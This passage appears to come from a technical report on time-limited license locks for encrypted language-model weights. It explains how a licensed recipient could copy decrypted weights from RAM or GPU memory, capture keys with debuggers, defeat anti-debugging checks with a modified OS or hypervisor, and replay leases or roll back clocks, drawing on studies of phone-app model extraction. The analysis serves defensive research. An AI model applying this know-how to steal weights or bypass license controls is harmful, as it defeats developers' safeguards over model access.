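Changing the keys does not help against someone who kept the old ones. Suppose the developer first distributed *C* = *E*(*K*, *W*), then revokes a customer and encrypts the same weights again with a new key:

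*C*′ = *E*(*K*′, *W*)

The former customer cannot open *C*′. But if they still have *C* and *K*, they can compute *D*(*K*, *C*) = *W* as before, and *W* is all that *C*′ contains. If they saved *W*, they don't need either file. Encrypting the weights again does help if a thief has *K* but no copy of *C*, though that protection is unlikely to last if the developer put *C* on a public website, where anyone could have downloaded and reposted it.

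A new version of the model has new weights, *W*′, so a revoked customer who never receives the key to *W*′ has to stay with the old version. How much this matters depends on what the customer wants the model for. A company that sells a product built on the model will lose business as competitors move to better ones, so the threat of losing updates may be enough to make it follow the license terms. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose that the old version already serves has much less to lose. Revocation is therefore better at protecting a developer's revenue than at taking away a dangerous capability.

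### The Ephemerizer and Vanish

Computer scientists have tried before to make data unreadable on a schedule by destroying its keys. Their designs are useful examples because the designers specified what the reader had to do or avoid doing.

In *The Ephemerizer*, Perlman (2005) proposed a server that creates keys, helps users decrypt data with them, and destroys each key at a set time. *A Hybrid PKI-IBC Based Ephemerizer System*, by Nair, Dashti and colleagues, describes one version. The server publishes a list of public keys with expiry dates. To send Bob a temporary message, Alice encrypts it with a random key *K*. She then wraps *K* twice, first with Bob's public key and then with one of the expiring public keys. To read the message, Bob sends the wrapped key to the server. If the expiry date has not passed, the server removes the outer layer, and Bob removes the inner one with his private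 key. After that date, the server deletes the matching private key, and nobody can remove the outer layer.

A thief who seizes Bob's computer the next day finds only ciphertext if Bob kept neither *K* nor the message. Nair and colleagues explicitly assume that Bob is a willing participant who securely deletes both after use. He doesn't want to keep the message, but he might lack the means to erase a disk thoroughly.

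They also found a flaw in this version of the protocol. An attacker who records Bob's exchange with the server can send part of it back before the expiry date, disguised as a new request. The server then decrypts the temporary key that protected its reply to Bob. With that key, the attacker can read the reply and obtain *K* without its expiring layer. Only Bob's long-term key still protects *K*, and the attacker can wait years for a chance to steal that key. Nair and colleagues suggest a repair that uses two separate expiring keys.

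Perlman's follow-up paper, *File System Design with Assured Delete*, applies the idea to stored files and deals with outages. If the server loses a key too early, the data is lost, but if it backs up the key, it may later fail to destroy every copy. Perlman's solution is to use several independent servers, none of which makes backups. The file system wraps its keys so that any *k* of the *n* servers are enough to unlock them.

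A developer could run license servers on the same principle, with outside organizations controlling some of them, so that honest customers would keep their access if one server failed, or perhaps even if the developer itself failed. Revocation would become harder, though, because if any *k* servers can approve a lease, the developer needs more than *n* − *k* of the *n* servers to refuse.

Perlman also describes revocation, with the example of a spy ship whose files are all locked with a remote key. If an enemy captures the ship, its owner tells the server to refuse anyone captured with it. This could work well because the crew wants the files to stay locked and the captors have never had access to them. A customer who turns against a model's developer, however, wants the weights unlocked and has already had access to them. Perlman says that the system does not by itself stop users from copying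 and storing decrypted data. He suggests that a tamper-proof reader could be added, but leaves it out of the design.

*Vanish*, a 2009 University of Washington system by Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, needed no trusted server. It encrypted a message with a random key, split the key into *n* shares, and scattered them over a distributed hash table, a storage network spread across many users' computers. Any *k* shares were enough to rebuild the key. Vanish used the Vuze network, which had more than a million computers and discarded stored data after eight hours. Once fewer than *k* shares remained, nobody could recover the key.

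Splitting each key into shares made expiry more reliable. In tests on the real network, about 1% of keys stored in one piece disappeared too early, and about 5% survived long after the deadline. With 50 shares, 45 of which were needed to rebuild the key, the probability of either fault fell below one in a thousand.

Like the Ephemerizer, Vanish depended on honest readers. Geambasu and colleagues assumed that people with legitimate access to a message trusted each other, and wrote that the system could not stop a user from leaking or keeping the plaintext. They designed it to protect against attackers who obtain a message after its key has expired, such as a lawyer who subpoenas an old email.

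In 2010, two research groups showed that Vanish failed even when readers were honest. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues joined the Vuze network under many false identities. Computers in the network routinely copy their data to neighbors, including new arrivals, to guard against loss, and the researchers kept what they received. Each identity could collect nearly everything stored in its neighborhood in about three minutes, so one program could use 160 identities one after another in eight hours. Anyone with such an archive could look up the shares of an expired message and rebuild its key.

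The attacker doesn't need every share. If *p* is the probability of catching any one share, the probability of recovering a message is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* shares from *n*. By default, Vanish used 10 shares and needed 7. An attacker who catches half the shares then recovers 17% of messages, but one who catches 80% recovers 88%, and one who catches 90% recovers almost 99%. The designers of Vanish had treated this relationship as a straight line, which hid how quickly the attack improves.

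"Vanish: Increasing Data Privacy with Self-Destructing Data" estimated that this kind of attack would cost about $860,000 a year. Wolchok and colleagues estimated that their most efficient version would recover 99% of messages for $5,900 a year.

An approved recipient of an encrypted model has an easier task than these attackers, who had to collect key fragments from a network of a million computers without knowing which messages would later matter. The recipient knows which model is worth keeping, and the license server sends the whole key to their machine.

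Wolchok and colleagues also worried that Vanish could leave its users worse off than if they had no protection, because people who believed their messages would disappear might write more freely and delete less. A model developer could make the same mistake by sending weights to customers it would otherwise have turned down, believing it could always take the weights back.

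## Copying decrypted weights from RAM and GPU memory

Once the loader has decrypted the weights, a recipient with administrator rights can copy them from the computer's memory.

### Why the GPU needs the real numbers

A language model consists of layers, and each layer spends most of its time multiplying its input by matrices of weights. If the input is a list of numbers *x* and the matrix is *W*, the layer calculates each output as

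*y*ᵢ = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ, summed over all *j*

Suppose a row of *W* contains two weights, 0.5 and −1.2, and the input is (2, 1). The output is 0.5 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.2. Encryption replaces the weights with random-looking bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, random bits can represent numbers as small as 10^−38 or as large as 10^38. The GPU could still do the multiplication, but the result would be unrelated to −0.2, and the next layer would take it as input.

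Some encryption methods allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for large models. Zhu et al.'s CryptoTensors paper cites a system that needs several minutes for a single pass through a model with about 100 million weights. Qwen3-32B has over 300 times as many weights and needs one pass for every token it generates.

In an OpenVINO blog post on encrypting a model file with AES and decrypting it at loading, Intel warns developers that "This method can only protect you model in disk" (sic). For protection in memory, it refers them to the Security Add-on and to SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment.

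### From the disk to the GPU

On its way to the GPU, a tensor passes through several places. On a machine that the recipient administers, these people and programs can read it:

| Place | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | The encrypted tensor | Anyone with the file, but it is useless without the key |
| Decryption buffer in RAM | The plaintext tensor | The loader and an administrator |
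| Object in RAM that the loader hands over | The plaintext tensor | The loader, the inference program and an administrator |
| Connection between RAM and GPU | The plaintext tensor in transit | Someone with physical access and a device that records the traffic |
| GPU memory | All the plaintext weights, for as long as the model runs | The inference program, the graphics driver, and an administrator, who can replace either |

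RAM does not always hold the whole model at once. When Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B in Transformers, RAM use peaked at about 10 gigabytes, evidently because the program freed RAM as it moved tensors to the GPU. GPU memory use reached 65.6 gigabytes, about the size of the complete model. Someone who copies RAM at a random moment may therefore get only fragments of the model, while GPU memory contains all of it.

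The third row of the table may be the most awkward for the developer. A loader has to give the plaintext tensors to an inference program, which in these tests was Transformers or vLLM. Both are open source, so the recipient can change them to save a copy of every tensor the loader passes to them, without having to read another program's memory.

### Why a raw copy is enough

A copy of memory is just a long run of bytes, but someone who knows a tensor's shape and starting point can read it easily. One tensor that Zhu and colleagues profiled has 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns. At two bytes per weight it fills 311,164,928 bytes. If it begins at address *a* and the program stores it row by row, the weight in row *i* and column *j* (counting from zero) is at

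*a* + 2 × (1,024*i* + *j*)

The recipient of a CryptoTensors file can already read the names and shapes of all the tensors in its header. The code that connects the layers is often public, especially if the developer started from an open-weight model.

The license check is part of the loader, so copying the decrypted weights does not copy the check. The weights are data and contain no instructions. The Safetensors format excludes executable code by design, because older model files could run malicious programs when opened. A decrypted model in that format therefore cannot check a date or contact a server.

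Forensic researchers have recovered models from memory images, files that record everything in a computer's memory at one moment. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool meant to let investigators examine the model in, for example, a crashed self-driving car, even if the stored file is encrypted. GPU memory holds the weights back to back, with nothing to show where one tensor ends and the next begins, so the tool starts in RAM, where the program keeps a description of the model, and uses that description to find the tensors on the GPU.

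The tool recovered all 30 test models with 100% accuracy and ran them in a new process. Recovering and restarting a model took up to six hours. The models were small by current standards, with at most about 94 million weights. But an approved recipient has an easier task than an investigator, because the recipient is running the program and can get the tensors' locations from it.

*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that use custom code. In its example, a drone's maker has encrypted the model's weights and altered its architecture. An existing tool could recover the 9.3 million weights from memory, but nobody could run them without the code for the custom layers. The paper's tool, Zen, found that code in the same memory image and identified the model as derived from YoloV5, a public image-recognition model. It then listed the changes and applied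 them to a public copy of YoloV5 so that the recovered model could run.

Zen identified the right public ancestor for all 21 types of model in the tests, including Llama 3. A custom architecture makes the job harder, but its code must still be on the recipient's machine for the model to run.

### Software that already makes copies

Ordinary software already copies model weights from GPU memory to disk, because anyone who trains or runs large models needs to save them. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes how PyTorch's standard save function stores a model. The function reserves space in RAM, copies the tensors there from the GPU, and writes the result to disk. A tensor is already one continuous run of bytes, so unlike most data in a program, it doesn't need conversion before it can go into a file.

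The CryptoTensors library has a save function too. It writes an ordinary, unencrypted Safetensors file unless the user supplies encryption settings.

Some tools can save a program's memory from outside, even if the developer insists on a closed inference program with no save function. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) presents an open-source tool of this kind that works with NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. On NVIDIA hardware, it pauses the program, has the graphics driver copy the GPU's contents into RAM, and saves them with the rest of the program's state.

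The checkpointing tool is meant to let long jobs survive crashes and interruptions. Training of the largest Llama 3.1 model, for instance, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. When Stoyanov and colleagues saved a smaller Llama 3.1 model during training on one H100 GPU, the tool stored 54 gigabytes of GPU memory in 77 seconds.

Such a snapshot is less convenient than a plain file of weights. It contains the whole program, including any license check, and on NVIDIA hardware it can be restored only on the same number and type of GPUs. A recipient who wants only the weights has to find them in the snapshot, much as the forensic tools do.

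NVIDIA uses snapshots to restart models in Dynamo, its software for serving large models to many users. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 46 restarts a day on a cluster of about 900 GPUs. Each restart took several minutes, and most followed a failure that left the GPU and its memory intact.

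They therefore also built a separate service that owns the weights in GPU memory. If the inference program crashes, the weights stay there, and a replacement program can read them without loading them again. Two programs can also read the same weights at once.

This is a sensible way to run a data center, but it conflicts with a license lock. The loader is supposed to erase the plaintext weights when a lease ends, and here they would stay on the GPU after the program that loaded them had shut down. To make the erasure work, a developer would have to prohibit the memory service or persuade its operator to clear the weights.

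### Thirteen seconds against two weeks

For a model with *P* weights of *b* bytes each, copied at *R* bytes per second, the copying time is

*t* = *P* × *b* / *R*

A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 64 gigabytes. Writing it to disk at 5 gigabytes per second takes 12.8 seconds. A 14-day lease is long enough to do this 94,500 times.

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each occupies 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it at 5 gigabytes per second takes 200 seconds, so a 14-day lease would allow 6,048 copies, made one after another.

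Some hardware can transfer data faster than 5 gigabytes per second. On a supercomputer with four GPUs per machine, Gossman and colleagues found that one machine could read about 7 gigabytes per second from shared storage and write about twice as fast. They also found that common saving software was much slower than the hardware allowed.

The Dynamo results are closer to this case, although they are for loading rather than saving. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues restored their largest model from a snapshot in 190 seconds. Its weights took up about 133 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, or more than 1,000 gigabytes in total, so the data moved at an average of at least 5.6 gigabytes per second. A smaller model, roughly the size of the 64-gigabyte example, took 40 seconds, partly because the system also had to restore the rest of the program.

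A recipient with slower equipment has to wait longer:

| Copying speed | 64 GB model | 1,000 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GB/s | 13 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 0.7 GB/s (the CRIUgpu test) | 1.5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 0.25 GB/s (a hard disk) | 4 minutes | 67 minutes |

Microsoft's connected containers tolerate a lost connection for 100 to 150 minutes. Even the slowest of these copies would finish within that time, so shortening the lease would not prevent copying. To make copying the smaller model take 14 days, the developer would have to limit the recipient to about 53 kilobytes per second, and a computer that slow could not load the model.

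The license server would not detect the copy either, because it receives only a valid request from an approved customer, followed by on-time renewals. By the time the developer has a reason to revoke access, the customer may have had the plaintext weights since the first day.

### Attackers with less access

*CloakLM*, the 2026 paper on shared data centers, covers attackers who can reach the hardware but not the software that runs the model. The paper assumes that the operating system, drivers and inference program are trustworthy because the company serving the model controls them. The attack might come from another customer's machine, a GPU on the same internal network, or a person with access to the building.

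Such an attacker gets raw bytes without a record of where each tensor is. *CloakLM* argues that the bytes alone are usually enough, because inference programs put weights in large contiguous blocks of memory and leave them there while the service runs. In tests with vLLM, more than 90% of the memory ranges were contiguous in physical memory too.

The researchers tested this by copying GPU memory with a modified graphics driver. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture. They grouped neighboring pages of memory into pieces and tried different orders until the model correctly answered a question whose answer they knew. Long unbroken stretches of memory keep the number of pieces small, which matters because even ten pieces can go in 3.6 million orders. The researchers reconstructed models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. Copying is much faster, taking about 45 seconds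 for 48 gigabytes, according to the paper.

An eight-hour search still takes only about a fortieth of a 14-day lease. An approved recipient can skip the search because their operating system and driver hold the memory map that an outside attacker lacks. *CloakLM* proposes scrambling the memory layout as a defense, but its threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can read this map.

An older attack did start from a paying customer. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) imagined someone at a company that licenses a model for perhaps a million dollars a year and would like to stop paying. They assumed that the developer had protected the computer and the GPU separately, for example with a trusted execution environment on the computer. The PCIe bus connecting the two was left exposed because it carried the weights unencrypted.

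The team first ran models they knew and noted which GPU programs each type of layer used. They then attached a commercial device that records bus traffic, ran the target model on a single image, and recorded up to several million data packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful. They worked out the order of the layers, their settings and their weights from the useful packets.

The researchers rebuilt all three test models on three different GPUs, taking 5 to 17 minutes for each. On 10,000 test images, the rebuilt models had exactly the same accuracy as the originals, which was 93.59% for the largest model.

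That model had only 15 million weights. The recording device could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, and a 500-megabyte model slightly exceeded this because the bus carries a lot besides weights. If traffic grew in proportion to model size, a 64-gigabyte model would produce more than 500 gigabytes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues suggested using a recorder with more memory or recording the model in several parts, but did not test either.

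The Hermes attack is now mainly of historical interest. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can encrypt bus traffic in a protected mode, and an administrator of an ordinary machine can copy the same weights from RAM or GPU memory without tapping the bus. The attack still shows that protecting the computer and the GPU is not enough if the weights travel between them in plaintext.

### Large models, several GPUs and unusual layouts

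A frontier model's size doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because it adds only minutes to the copying. A recipient who can run a 1,000-gigabyte model can presumably also afford a disk large enough to store it. Sending the copy to someone else over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. The model's size does limit who can use a leaked copy, because running it requires a machine as powerful as the original recipient's.

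Large models also run on several GPUs, each holding part of every large matrix. If two GPUs hold the upper and lower halves of *W*, the recipient copies both and joins them. The copies can run in parallel, so more GPUs may save time.

Saving an entire program that runs on several GPUs has been harder than copying only the model's weights, because the tool must also restore the connections between the GPUs. In April, *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting models faster, noted that NVIDIA's checkpointing feature could not yet be applied directly to inference spread over several GPUs. By September, Dynamo was restoring snapshots of models running on eight GPUs. It records the connections, removes them before saving, and rebuilds them afterwards.

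Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, reduces the precision of the weights a recipient can copy. The developer replaces each weight *w* with a small whole number *q* and a scale *s* shared by many weights, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 5, which the program reads as 0.5. Nobody can recover the missing 0.037 from the copy.

A developer who distributes only a quantized version therefore keeps the more precise original safe. But a copy of the quantized weights works as well as the product the customer was paying for. It is also quicker to make, because 32 billion weights at four bits each take up 16 gigabytes, which can be copied in about three seconds at the same speed.

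Inference programs may also rearrange weights to suit a particular GPU. The program's code has to match the arrangement to calculate correctly, so the recipient can work out the arrangement from the code and reverse it, or run the copied weights in the same program. If the source code is secret and the recipient has only the compiled program, working out the arrangement may take considerable skill, but only one recipient has to do it and share the result.

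Copying the weights from memory works only if the recipient can read that memory. Phone owners usually lack administrator rights, though researchers have still extracted models from apps. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that hardware memory encryption does not interfere with Zen. GPUs with a trusted execution environment could also block a recipient, but according to *CloakLM* they restrict access to GPU memory and leave the weights there in plaintext. Anyone who gets past that restriction can still copy them.

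## Watching the program with a debugger

A bulk copy of memory contains everything a program holds at one moment, so the recipient still has to work out which bytes are the weights. They can avoid much of that work by watching the loader while it runs. A debugger, the tool programmers use to find faults, pauses a program at a chosen point and displays the data it is handling. Instrumentation works without the pause, by inserting code into the running program to record what a chosen function receives and returns.

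### Choosing the moment

In the CryptoTensors design, the first useful moment to watch is when the master key *M* arrives. The secure connection to the license server protects *M* from anyone tapping the network, but the loader has to decrypt it and pass it to the function that unwraps the data keys. Someone watching that function with a debugger can read the 32 bytes of *M*, even if the loader erases them a fraction of a second later and a later memory copy would not contain them.

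The key is also much easier to pass on than the weights because it fits in a text message. If all customers share the same *M*, it opens every copy of the encrypted file.

The next opportunity comes when the decryption function finishes, because a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) then holds a plaintext tensor. The program had to pass the buffer's starting address and length to the function, so the observer can read both instead of searching for the tensor.

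After that, the loader passes the weights to the inference program through a loading function. Watching this function helps if the developer has disguised the decryption code, because many inference programs are open source and anyone can look up how they load a model.

### A test on phone apps

Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from phones, because app developers were shipping encrypted models long before anyone proposed locking large language models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores for files and program libraries typical of machine learning, and found 1,468 apps with a model on the device.

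The researchers judged whether a model was encrypted by measuring how random its bytes looked. On a scale from 0 to 8, encrypted files score almost exactly 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) did not protect their models at all, so anyone could get those models by unpacking the app. Only 26% of the machine-learning apps on Google Play protected their models, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

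For the encrypted models, the researchers built a tool that watched each app as it ran on their own phones. They kept it simple to represent an attacker who is knowledgeable but not extremely skilled. The tool mainly worked by copying the contents of large buffers just before the app freed the memory.

The tool checked memory when the app freed it, because by then the app had loaded and decrypted the whole model. Apps also free memory through a few standard functions that their developers did not write, so the tool did not need to know how a particular app decrypted its model. To identify models in unfamiliar formats, the researchers looked for a buffer the same size as the encrypted file, because programmers nearly always reserve exactly that much space for the decrypted result.

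The researchers tried the tool on 82 apps. They got 29 to run their models and extracted the model from 18 of those (62%, although the paper reports 66%). The paper lists 15 of the extracted models individually, and the tool captured 12 of them as the app freed their buffers. The apps could have prevented this with very little extra work by overwriting the buffers with zeros first, but they evidently did not. Overwriting them would not have stopped the tool's other methods, which captured the remaining three models during loading, during decryption, and in a copy of the app's memory.

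The results affected many more than 18 apps, because developers often buy the same model from a specialist company such as SenseTime. In all, 347 apps, or about 40% of those with protected models, used the extracted models with the same protection. The most widely shared model, which checks that the camera sees a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps.

The team contacted 12 companies about the leaks and heard back from five. One was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. Another assumed that malicious users might eventually get hold of some model data but could not put it to practical use.

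### More encryption did not help

Some developers added a second layer of encryption. An app for online loans contained two models from SenseTime, one to read identity cards and one to detect live faces. The developer had encrypted each model, packed the models together and encrypted the package. The researchers could find only two encrypted files in the app, but the tool captured six buffers. One buffer was the same size as one of the files and contained an archive of further encrypted files. Another held the decrypted version of a model from that archive.

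Double encryption fails here for the same reason as single encryption. The app must remove every layer before it can run the model, and an observer who waits until the last layer is gone doesn't have to break any of them.

Another app encrypted the code that decrypted and executed its model, and ran that code inside a customized browser window. The main method found nothing because the app did not free its memory in the usual way. The researchers then copied the app's working memory while the model was in use and found the weights there. This cruder technique worked because it did not depend on knowing which function to watch.

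A third developer left its malware-detection model unencrypted and instead encrypted the list of more than a thousand app characteristics that the model takes as input. Without the list, a thief would not know what to feed the model. The researchers recovered the list by watching the decryption function. A secret input format would protect a language model even less, because the recipient must be able to send it text to use it.

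### Why many attempts failed

The 62% leaves out the 53 apps that never ran their models during the test. Some could not be installed or did not allow instrumentation. Others required a phone number from a particular region or a local bank account to reach the feature that used the model. The researchers allowed two hours per app. Three of the 82 apps had no encrypted model.

The other 11 failures are more relevant to license locks, because these apps did run their models. Sun and colleagues attribute them to the limits of their methods. The main method misses a model if the app uses its own memory-management functions or keeps the buffer until it exits. To watch the loading or decryption function, the researchers first had to find it, and they could not do so where developers had disguised the code.

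Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) later reran both parts of the study on about 210,000 newer Android apps for *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models stored on devices. They still found unprotected models easily, with 49% of all models, or 34% after removing duplicates, in plaintext. But when they tried to extract 10 encrypted models in formats that the tool supported, they did not get a complete, useful copy of any of them. Several apps again required phone numbers or bank accounts, and the tool had trouble determining where a model started and ended in memory.

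Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, had to extract models from existing apps before adding hidden ownership marks to them. In a pilot study, the 2020 method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies lacked information about the model's inputs and outputs, which the researchers recovered by recording more of the app's function calls. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the tool copied a buffer before the app had filled it. The researchers did not solve that problem in general, because any developer can write a new decryption function.

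Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) discuss phones in a survey also called *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They consider it practical for attackers to observe a model on their own devices, but describe stealing one as "far from trivial" when developers use custom encryption and custom inference software.

An approved recipient of a large model would face fewer of these obstacles. They have an account and run the model every day, so they don't need to work out how to start it. They can spend weeks on one model, whereas the researchers had only hours for each of the many models they studied. If the developer uses a documented file format and a popular inference program, the recipient can look up where a tensor begins and what input the model takes. A developer that writes its own inference software removes that last advantage, but has to maintain the software and persuade customers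 to use it.

### Licenses that several companies shared

Sun and colleagues also found a way to use some models without extracting them. The companies that sold the models issued a license file with their software, which checked the file before decrypting the model. App developers usually shipped this file unprotected inside the app, so someone could copy the license from a paying customer's app and run the same software with it.

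The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies used the same license. Twelve companies shared one of these licenses, which the researchers took as a sign of probable illegal use. Some of the sharing may be innocent, for example if one contractor built apps for several clients.

Face++, a Chinese seller of face-recognition software, offered two types of license at the time. An offline license cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year and let a company run the software on any number of devices without a network connection. The seller could not count those devices or refuse one. With an online license, each device had to identify itself to the seller before it could use the software. For software that locates points on a face, a pack of up to 10,000 authorizations cost $10,000, or as little as a dollar per device.

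Online licenses are harder to steal profitably, because each extra device uses up an authorization from the pack and the seller can see the count rise. A thief could still use some authorizations before the paying customer noticed. A signed lease tied to one account and machine would give stronger protection, if the loader checked both. A license for unlimited devices can't be tied to one machine, but it could at least be tied to the app.

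### SafetyCore had no encryption to break

A later attack on a much more prominent target appears similar. SafetyCore, a Google service for Android, checks images for nudity so that Google Messages can blur them. Its model runs on the phone to keep users' pictures private. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) obtained the model and used it to work out how to alter images so that SafetyCore would misjudge them.

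They got SafetyCore's model without a debugger. It was an ordinary TensorFlow Lite file among the service's downloaded files, and they recognized it by a four-character signature near the start. The model was therefore unprotected, like those in the 41% of apps from the earlier study.

In a separate argument about encrypted models, Guyomard and colleagues write that a person with privileged access to the device can watch the loading function and copy the model as it passes through. This would also work if the app downloaded the model into memory each time without storing it on disk. The argument is sound, and the phone-app experiments support it, but the SafetyCore attack did not test it.

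### Using a model without having its weights

A debugger can also let someone use a model without getting a copy of it. In the January 2026 test of Core ML, Pastuszak got predictions from an encrypted model without extracting its key. An app has to pass its input to the model somewhere, so Pastuszak traced the functions involved and called them from a debugger with chosen inputs.

Someone was able to use the model outside the app's normal controls without breaking Apple's encryption. Pastuszak calls the approach ugly but says it makes other people's encrypted models usable. The article does not describe an attempt to copy the decrypted weights from memory, so it does not show whether that would have worked.

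The tool DeMistify automates this kind of use. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a May 2026 survey by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, describes how it finds a model in an app, identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run the model, and writes a script that operates this code. The script can bypass restrictions such as license checks. DeMistify got the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%) to work this way. The survey concludes that encryption and disguised code are not enough. The 83% measures how often the tool could use a model, and does not mean that it copied the weights of 1,250 encrypted models.

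For a license lock, the difference between use and possession is important:

| | Using the model through its own software | Having the plaintext weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need the developer's software? | Yes | No |
| Can the person run it elsewhere? | Only where the software and license work | On any suitable machine |
| Can they fine-tune it? | Only if the software allows it | Yes |
| Does it stop when the lease ends? | Yes, if the loader still enforces the lease | No |

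A lease can still limit someone who can only call the loader's functions, because those functions stop working if the loader shuts down when the lease ends. A tool that skips the license check also removes this limit, but the person still depends on the developer's software and has to get past any new check added in an update.

Someone who can use the model can also get something close to a copy of it by sending it many inputs, recording its answers and training a second model to imitate it. Nayan and colleagues describe many such attacks, mostly on image classifiers and standard research datasets, and doubt that the results generalize. A lease limits how long the person can collect answers but does not affect an imitation they have already trained. Imitating a large model would take far more work than copying its weights, and the result would probably be worse, so an approved recipient who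 can read the weights from memory has little reason to try.

### Anti-debugging checks and obfuscation

Developers can make a loader harder to watch by adding anti-debugging checks. The loader then looks for signs of an observer and does not decrypt the weights if it finds any. It can check through the operating system whether a debugger is attached. It can time a short piece of its own code, which takes much longer than usual to run if someone keeps pausing the program. It can also compare its code in memory with the original, since instrumentation often changes the first few instructions of the function it monitors. On a phone, it can look for signs that the owner has gained administrator rights.

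A recipient who finds such a check can try to remove it, so developers usually combine the checks with obfuscation. Obfuscated code works the same way as the original but is much harder for a person to follow. A developer might replace a function name like "decrypt_weights" with a meaningless one, hide readable text, split simple operations into many steps, and add code that does nothing useful.

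These measures slow attackers down, as the failures on phones suggest, but obfuscation can disguise only the developer's own code. The tool Sun and colleagues built captured most of its models at the system's standard functions for freeing memory, so it did not matter how confusing the rest of the app was.

Some researchers also obfuscate the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, a tool that renames a model's parts, hides its parameters and disguises its structure, but makes the app larger. Obfuscation makes the model harder to understand or modify. It does less to stop someone from running the model because, as Sun and colleagues point out, an attacker can reuse an obfuscated model as a black box, without knowing how it works. There are also theoretical limits on what obfuscation can hide.

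Developers can release new checks regularly, so that a method of watching last month's loader no longer works. Many companies protect frequently updated software this way. It offers less protection for weights, because once a recipient captures the plaintext weights from one version of the loader, later improvements can't protect that model.

### Observing from below

An anti-debugging check depends on the loader getting reliable information about the machine it runs on. Most of that information comes from the operating system, which also starts programs, gives them memory, reads files for them and manages their network connections. A recipient who can modify the operating system can change the information it gives the loader and record the data that passes through it.

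If the loader checks whether a debugger is attached, a modified operating system can always report that none is. If the loader measures how long an operation took, the system can subtract the time the loader spent paused. If the loader checks its own code for changes, it finds none, because the recipient has put the observation code in the operating system and left the loader unchanged.

A modified graphics driver can also copy the decrypted weights, because the program must give it the location and size of each tensor to send to the GPU. This works however well the developer has hidden the decryption function.

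If the loader also inspects the operating system, the recipient can use a hypervisor, a program that runs an entire operating system inside a simulated computer. The hypervisor can pause that computer and read its memory without modifying the operating system inside. Game pirates have used hypervisors against copy protection.

Observing the program from below can be difficult. A simulated computer may behave slightly differently from a real one, particularly in its timing, and a good check can look for these differences. The recipient may also see so much data that finding the right moment takes days. Unlike most phone owners, who cannot replace their operating system, a company that runs a large model on its own server usually chooses and installs the operating system itself, and can employ people who know it well.

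The license server could release the key only after receiving an attestation report in which the hardware confirms that the operating system is unmodified. An unmodified operating system might still let its administrator attach a debugger, so the hardware would also have to confirm that this system does not allow it. In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues call the theft of models from users' devices "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protection, such as a trusted execution environment.

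## Replaying, faking or removing the license check

A recipient who cannot read the plaintext weights can attack the license check instead. If the attack succeeds, the model still runs in the developer's software, even after the license expires or the server refuses authorization.

### Reusing an old answer

A replay attack reuses an approval that the server gave while the license was valid. The secure connection to the server doesn't prevent this, because it ends on the recipient's machine, where an administrator can read what arrives. Checking the approval's signature doesn't help either, because the server did sign it.

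The usual defense is the random number *N* in each lease request. Suppose *N* has 128 bits and the recipient has recorded one approval an hour for a year, or 8,760 in total. The probability that the loader's next number matches the one in any recorded approval is 8,760 / 2^128, or about 3 in 10^35.

This only works if the number is new each time. Programs normally get random numbers from the operating system, and a recipient who has modified the operating system can make it supply last month's number again, so that last month's approval matches.

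The random number also doesn't prevent reuse of a lease saved on disk, which the loader will accept any number of times until the end time *T*.

### Setting back the clock

An offline loader checks a lease's expiry date against the machine's clock, so an administrator can keep using a lease that ended on June 30 by setting the clock back to June 20.

The loader can guard against this by saving the latest clock reading and refusing to run if the clock ever shows an earlier time. This catches a clock that jumps backward, but not one that runs slowly. If the clock runs at a fraction *f* of its proper speed, a lease of length *L* lasts for *L*/*f*, so at one-tenth speed a 14-day lease lasts 140 days. If the clock is stopped whenever the model is idle, a 14-day lease allows 336 hours of use, which is eleven months at an hour a day.

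The rule can also lock out an honest customer. If a fault briefly sets the clock to 2036, *m* jumps ten years ahead, and the loader won't start even after the customer corrects the time.

A better defense is to get the time from a source the recipient cannot set. The license server can sign the current time together with *N*, but the loader then has to be online. A trusted clock inside a tamper-resistant chip works offline if it has its own power supply. Its readings reach the loader through the operating system, so the chip has to sign each one, together with a new random number from the loader so that nobody can replay an old reading.

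### Restoring a saved machine

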